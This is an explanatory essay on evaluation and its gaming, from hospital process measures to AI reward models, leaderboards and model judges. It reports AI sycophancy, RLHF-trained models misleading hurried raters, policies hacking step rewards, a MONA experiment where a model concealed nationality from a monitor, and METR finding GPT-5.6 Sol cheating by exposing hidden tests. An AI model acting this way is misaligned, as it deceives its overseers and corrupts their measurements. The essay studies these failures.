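In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The usual evaluations looked good, and users in a trial liked the model. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Campbell would have distrusted the good numbers because they already conflicted with the testers' accounts before release.

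Training a model on human ratings can also make people worse at judging its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on difficult reading questions and programming tasks and had people judge the answers within a time limit. After training, people approved the answers more often, but the answers were no more often correct, and people accepted more of the wrong ones. Training had reinforced whatever persuaded the hurried judges, though nobody had told the models to mislead them.

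### Preference leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates ratings from the votes, much as chess federations do from game results. Visitors choose their own questions, so there is no fixed test for developers to train their models on, and most voters have no stake in which model wins.

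*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that some companies had advantages on Chatbot Arena. A few could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. That version would then appear likely to beat an identical model 53 percent of the time, a small difference that can still change places in a close ranking. The advantage is larger if the versions differ in style, because the company can then find out which style voters like.

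The companies also received unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available parameters received about 30 percent combined. In their experiment, training a model on more of this data raised its win rate on Arena-style questions from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

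Llama 4 shows what a company can gain from tuning a model to the voters on Chatbot Arena. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version, optimized for conversation, that ranked near the top. The version it released to the public ranked far lower. Chatbot Arena's operators have published rankings that adjust for length and formatting, which are biases they can measure. Agreement and confidence are harder to adjust for, since an answer's confidence is often justified.

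### Model judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers because they are cheap and fast. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether such judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91 percent of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9 percent of the time.

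Better models clearly resisted this trick, and current judges are much stronger than any of the three. But in the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, recent reward models still often failed to catch broken legal reasoning and missing caveats, which are harder to spot than a repeated list. A developer who removes one surface bias from a judge should therefore expect training to exploit another.

A judge can also do better with more information. When GPT-4 graded answers to mathematics questions, it made 14 errors in 20 cases without a reference answer and 3 with one.

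### When the model argues its own case

Some judges get explanations from the system they are judging, such as a model's account of why its code is safe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI persuades people compared with skilled humans, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI (median 14 minutes), and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with an unrelated chat.

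| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also received eight hours of coaching, during which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The gain from coaching was too small to distinguish from chance.

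The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to match human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when claims were false, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

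In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI by 21.3 pence. Neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

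The participants were online volunteers giving opinions on policy questions, which have no answer key, so the study does not measure how often a trained reviewer would approve bad work. But trained reviewers could share the weakness it found. A reviewer with 14 minutes to check 37 claims has about 23 seconds for each, even without reading anything else. Fading gives little protection either, because a reviewer's approval takes effect immediately.

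### Giving the judge a better chance

The experiment suggests the simple precaution of limiting how much a model can write to its judge and how fast. With 12 claims, the same 14 minutes allow 70 seconds for each. But the AI in the experiment was as persuasive as champion debaters even when limited this way, so the judge also needs a way to check claims without relying on the model's account of them.

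*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people checking factual claims in AI outputs with an AI assistant. People relied too much on the assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. A review tool should therefore show reviewers the evidence, since a second opinion can also be wrong. Using the AI's ratings where it was confident and people's ratings elsewhere gave better results than using either alone.

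Written criteria make a judge more consistent and show in advance what counts. For *HealthBench*, an OpenAI test published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, such as whether an answer tells the patient to seek emergency care. A model then checks each answer against the criteria for that conversation. A longer answer scores higher only if the extra text meets another criterion, which removes much of the reward for padding. But a list of criteria is itself an indicator, and training on one can lead to overoptimization, as it did in *Rubric Dropout*. A judge needs permission to mark down a bad answer even if it meets every criterion, and the developer should treat each such case as a fault in the list.

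A judge should also have no stake in the result. For people, this rules out a supervisor's friends and rivals, and Prendergast and Topel's model suggests not tying pay to the judge's report where possible. For models, users have a stake in the answers they rate, though this is less obvious. When someone asks a chatbot whether his business plan is sound, his thumbs-up partly records how much he enjoyed the answer. An independent rater who reads the same conversation loses nothing if the answer is discouraging. But that rater knows less about the business, so the developer has to supply the plan, the figures and enough time to read them.

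## Checking how the work was done: program fidelity, clinical process measures and step-by-step supervision

Judges often see only finished work, and a fluent answer can hide poor reasoning. Evaluators and machine learning researchers have therefore also tried to check how people or models reach a result. A process measure records how somebody did the work, such as whether a doctor gave aspirin after a heart attack, while an outcome measure records the result, such as whether the patient survived.

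### Structure, process and outcome

The physician Avedis Donabedian made the terms structure, process and outcome standard in medicine. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, his 1966 paper (reprinted as Donabedian, 2005), described them as three things an assessor can examine. Structure is the setting, such as equipment, staff qualifications and the way a hospital is run. Process is what doctors do for patients, and outcome is what happens to them afterward.

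Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care, but he thought they had serious limits. Patients recover or die for many reasons besides their treatment, and some results take decades to appear. A death rate depends on what medicine can do as well as on whether doctors did it, and it does not show which part of the care went wrong. Even technically successful treatment can do harm. For example, fixing a dislocated hip in the standard position could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day on the floor or in the saddle.

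Process measures directly assess whether doctors did what medicine currently regards as good practice, so they are only as good as current medical knowledge. Donabedian wrote in a 1988 article, quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, that assessment is "bounded by the strengths and weaknesses of our clinical science".

Most studies of process relied on patients' records, and Donabedian asked whether their assessors were rating the record or the care. Records could be wrong. In one hospital the pathologist reported an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65 percent of tissue samples, when the true figure was 5 to 8 percent. Records could also be incomplete. Researchers in Michigan changed their verdict on whether a hospital stay was necessary or the right length in 12.6 percent of cases after also interviewing the doctors. Assessors could watch doctors at work, but doctors may work differently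 when they know someone is watching. These problems existed before anyone paid doctors for what the records contained.

### Programs that nobody delivered

Evaluators of social programs have another reason to examine process. If a town pays for tutoring and test scores don't rise, tutoring may not work, or the tutors may not have turned up. Implementation fidelity is how closely staff followed a program's design. Charters and Jones (1973), in *On the Risk of Appraising Non-Events in Program Evaluation*, warned that researchers could compare an "innovative" school with an ordinary one without noticing that teachers in both taught the same way.

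Dobson and Cook (1980), in *Avoiding Type III Error in Program Evaluation*, gave the name "Type III error" to the mistake of judging a program that staff never properly delivered. The name extends the two standard errors in statistics. A Type I error is finding an effect that does not exist, and a Type II error is missing one that does.

Suppose tutoring raises a pupil's score by 10 points, but only a fifth of the enrolled pupils receive any. The average gain is then 2 points, and detecting an effect a fifth as large takes 25 times as many pupils. An evaluation of ordinary size would probably miss this gain, and the tutoring would appear to have failed. *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* describes the sociologist Peter Rossi's Iron Law, which says that evaluators of large social programs should expect to find no net effect on average. Poor delivery may partly explain the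 law, but a program can also fail when it is delivered perfectly.

In *The Effectiveness of Functional Family Therapy for Youth With Behavioral Problems in a Community Practice Setting*, Sexton and Turner (2010) compared young offenders whose families received the therapy with others on ordinary probation. Overall, the therapy did no better, but fidelity data changed the conclusion. When therapists followed the method closely, felony reoffending over the next year was 35 percent lower than on probation, and when they departed from it, reoffending was higher than on probation.

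The researchers did not randomly assign therapists to follow the method. Those who followed it may have been more skilled in general, so the 35 percent is probably due partly to the therapists as well as the therapy. Officials can still use the overall result to judge what to expect from paying for this therapy with the therapists available. The result for careful therapists suggests that better training or supervision might be worth trying before dropping the program.

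### Recorded steps and real care

Mant (2001), in *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care*, argued that process measures detect differences in quality more easily than outcomes do. An invented example shows why. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death after a heart attack from 12 percent to 9 percent, and Hospital A gives it to 90 percent of eligible patients while Hospital B gives it to 60 percent. The last column gives the number of patients needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

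| Measure | Hospital A | Hospital B | Patients needed at each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients who get the drug | 90% | 60% | about 30 |
| Deaths | 9.3% | 10.2% | about 17,000 |

At 500 heart attack patients a year, the comparison of deaths would take 34 years.

The drug measure also depends less on case mix, the differences in how ill each hospital's patients are. If A's patients were sicker, with a 15 percent risk of death without the drug, A's death rate would be 11.6 percent. A would look worse than B on deaths even though it gave better care, but the drug measure would still favor A. Lilford, Mohammed and colleagues (2004), in *Use and Misuse of Process and Outcome Data in Managing Performance of Acute Medical Care*, concluded that officials should not use outcome comparisons to judge hospitals. They advised people who want to improve care to measure directly whether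 staff follow clinical standards.

The example assumes that the drug works and that the record is accurate. Britain tested the second assumption on a large scale in 2004, when it began to pay general practitioners for their scores on 146 indicators under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Many of these indicators were process measures, such as recording a patient's blood pressure or giving advice on smoking.

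Doran, Fullwood and colleagues (2006), in *Pay-for-Performance Programs in Family Practices in the United Kingdom*, found that the typical English practice met the clinical indicators for 83.4 percent of eligible patients in the first year. Practices could exclude patients for whom an indicator was unsuitable, such as those who refused treatment, and the typical practice excluded 6 percent. But 91 practices excluded more than 15 percent, which may have raised their scores.

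The high scores partly reflect improvements in quality that began before the scheme. Stephen Campbell, Reeves and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England*, followed 42 practices from 1998 to 2007. Improvement sped up after 2004 for asthma and diabetes but not for heart disease, and it had slowed for all three by 2007. The quality of unrewarded care for asthma and heart disease declined.

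The clearest evidence about the records comes from 2014, when the government stopped paying for some indicators. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 indicators that lost payment with six that kept it, at 2,819 practices. Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points in a year, and thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points. The six indicators that kept payment barely changed.

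Laboratory results enter a patient's file automatically, but doctors have to record advice by hand. Some of the 62-point decline in recorded advice must therefore reflect advice that doctors still gave but no longer recorded, or advice they had earlier recorded but barely given. The data cannot show how much of the decline each explains. The decline in thyroid tests shows that payment had also bought some real care.

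*Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality in the UK* (Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues, 2016) compared Britain with other rich countries. Deaths from the conditions the scheme targeted fell by an extra 3.7 per 100,000 people in Britain, but the uncertainty around that estimate ranged from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 0.8. This is weak evidence against the scheme, since even a real improvement in process may change deaths too little to detect, but it does mean that nobody has shown that years of high process scores saved lives.

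### Rewarding each step of a solution

In model training, outcome supervision rewards a correct final answer, and process supervision rewards each correct step toward it. Checking only the answer can reward bad reasoning. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods at DeepMind, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. For the process labels, people read model-written solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. The researchers measured the share of final answers that were wrong and the share of correct answers whose solutions contained at least one faulty step. The table shows four of their models. Each generated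 96 solutions per problem and used a reward model to choose among them.

| Starting model | Source of the reward | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with a few examples | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompted with a few examples | Reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Trained on human-written solutions | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
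| Trained on human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues stress the contrast between 12.4 and 3.8 percent, which checking only final answers would not have revealed. But those two models also started differently. Among the models that had learned from human-written solutions, rewarding only the final answer left about as few faulty steps as rewarding each step did. The figures are also noisy, because they rest on 200 answers per model and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4 percent would be 2.1 percent if only mistakes marked by both raters were counted, and 22.8 percent if mistakes marked by either were counted.

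Even a reward model trained only on final-answer labels agreed better with people's judgments of the steps than with those labels. On simple problems, recognizing sound arithmetic may be the easiest way to predict a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may not hold elsewhere.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and far more labels. OpenAI had people judge 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, then used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so ten steps at 98 percent score 0.82, and lowering one of them to 30 percent reduces the score to 0.25.

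When the process reward model picked from many solutions, 78.2 percent of its choices were correct. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over a reward model trained on final answers (the outcome model) at about 8 percent. On recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, the process model chose correctly 72.9 percent of the time and the outcome model 63.8 percent.

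The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which both learned from the same solutions, labeled by their best process model instead of by people. Process supervision still did better. But they used the reward models only to choose among solutions from a fixed generator, and deliberately did not train the generator against them. The experiment therefore could not show how optimizing a policy against the step scores would affect those scores.

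### How policies game the steps

In later experiments, policies trained on step scores found ways to raise them. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With one reward model, Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4 percent. With another, Qwen, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single error-free sentence, a promise to solve the problem step by step, and stop.

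Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the Skywork policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward, which had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, fell to 0.472, so 43 percent of the gain came from style. Yet the same rewording had changed the scores of ordinary solutions by less than 0.1 in nearly every case, so a check made before training would have found the reward model insensitive to style.

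The experiment is an extreme case. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) obtained a much better result with a more capable policy. They trained their judge without human labels or known answers. Instead, a language model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became the training label. A policy trained on this judge solved 47.4 percent of problems, averaged over six tests, against 43.9 percent for a policy rewarded for matching the known answer. This lead is less reliable than it looks because the average weights small and large tests equally. On each of two AIME tests with 30 problems apiece, the policy trained on the step judge led by one problem.

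The 47.4 percent came from rewarding the judge's verdict on the whole solution. When Rahman and colleagues compared several reward rules on three of the tests, a rule that also used the verdicts on single steps did somewhat better, at 44.0 percent against 41.1. It withheld credit from faulty steps in accepted solutions and blame from sound steps in rejected ones. But adding a bonus for the share of correct steps gave the worst result of the rules they compared. Suppose a wrong solution has four steps, three of them correct, so 75 percent pass. If the policy splits the correct steps into 19 trivial ones, 95 percent pass and the solution is still wrong. Ridgway's complaint about combined measures applies here too, since each way of combining step scores led to its own trick:

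| Reward for the steps | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|
| Lowest score of any step (Tiwari and colleagues, Qwen) | One harmless sentence |
| Score of the last step (Tiwari and colleagues, Skywork) | Elaborate, fluent and wrong reasoning |
| Share of steps correct (Rahman and colleagues) | Simple operations split into many steps |
| Total divided by the number of steps (Rahman and colleagues) | The whole solution as a single step |

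Policies in the same study also learned to append an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The judge graded the appended problem and gave full marks. Format rules stopped this, and penalties on the number of steps limited the splitting and merging.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar sequence in a model trained to write critiques of answers. Its process reward depended on how closely its critiques matched human ones. When the reward measured only how many human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. The developers changed the formula, but after longer training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. They then instructed the grader to check for repetition first, which addresses only that problem.

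Rewarding form alone has the same weakness as paying for ticking a box. In an experiment with chart questions, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a reward for correct format rose 4.7-fold during training while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

### Checks that need no learned judge

The Chinese company DeepSeek used no learned judges of reasoning to train the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Instead, a program compared final answers with known ones or ran code against test cases, and the model received a further reward for keeping to a set format. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek had found that learned reward models, whether they judged steps or answers, were open to reward hacking in large-scale training. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek gave two other reasons for dropping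 step judges early on: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

As a result of this choice, the first version of DeepSeek's model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it harder to read. DeepSeek later rewarded the model for the share of its words that were in the right language, which is itself a process measure, and performance dropped slightly.

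Checking answers does not prevent gaming either. *Kevin* reports that weaker models copied reference programs and that a stronger model gamed its task more subtly. Asked to merge several operations into one fast routine, the stronger model merged the easy ones and left the operation that most needed optimizing unchanged.

A program can check steps as well as answers if the steps have a fixed form. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attaches a contract to each operation a model uses, specifying the type of output it must return. A step that should return a list of dates fails if it returns a paragraph. Nobody has to label steps, and fluent wording does not affect the result, but a list of the wrong dates could still pass. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists another compromise among methods for coding, in which the reward for good reasoning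 depends on the result of running the code. Persuasive reasoning then receives no reward if the program fails, but it can still receive too much if the program passes by a trick.

Few such programs exist outside mathematics and code. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it an open question whether models trained to judge mathematical steps can find errors in medicine, law or biology, where mistakes are less clear-cut. Step rewards also put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's rule on reasoning traces is meant to avoid.

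### Approving each step and ignoring the result

When a task has several stages, an early step can corrupt a later reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, addresses this with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward, plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what actually happens.

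In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A grader rewarded tests for being correct but not for being thorough. Suppose thorough and trivial tests each earn 1 point, and the code that follows earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1 with trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so it favors trivial tests. MONA scores the tests on their own, giving 1 in both cases, so it favors neither. Even a small bonus from the overseer for thorough tests would make MONA favor them, while ordinary training would need a bonus of more than 0.4.

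The experiment went the same way. Ordinary training produced simple tests and high reward, but the code did badly on held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and wrote better code, although both methods used the same graders. The size of the gap may not carry over to normal training, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to give training something to improve.

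A loan experiment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model summarized an application without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The model given ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor detected nothing wrong. In one case the model described the same finances more skeptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as cash flow alone allowed.

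The overseer must not know the results. In a variant, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how well a frozen copy of a model did after taking over the task. The trained model learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary, and the hacking came back.

An agent trained with MONA misses strategies that work for reasons the overseer cannot foresee. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Donabedian's process measures have the same limit, since doctors score well on them for following accepted practice and not for using a better treatment that nobody yet recognizes.

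MONA also does not stop a trick that fits into a single step, such as writing the expected test answers into the code or giving a flattering reply. Developers have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems and suggest better monitoring first. They expect it to matter for models whose plans people can no longer follow.

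### A test that the model did not take as designed

Fidelity matters in testing models as well as in training them. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can run.

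METR detected more cheating in the model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies to raise the score. In one task, the model planted code in its intermediate submissions that revealed hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
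|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take people about 20 hours. It solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 40 percent if the cheating attempts are left out and 70 percent if they count as successes. Its 50 percent horizon is therefore below 20 hours under the first two rules and above 20 hours under the third.

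Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, so it may understate the model's ability. Leaving the cheating attempts out assumes that the remaining ones are typical, but they probably are not, because a model is more likely to cheat when a task is hard. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Judging family therapy only by the results of careful therapists has the same weakness. Counting cheating as success measures the model's skill at getting past the test along with its skill at the work.

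METR regards none of the three numbers as a robust measure of what the model can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put the model level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR instead used the general trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

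Even the standard method depends on catching the cheating. If METR's checks missed two of the five cheating attempts in the invented example, the measured success rate would be 40 percent instead of 20. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, but said it could become more worried if later models appeared to cheat much less, because they might have learned to hide it.
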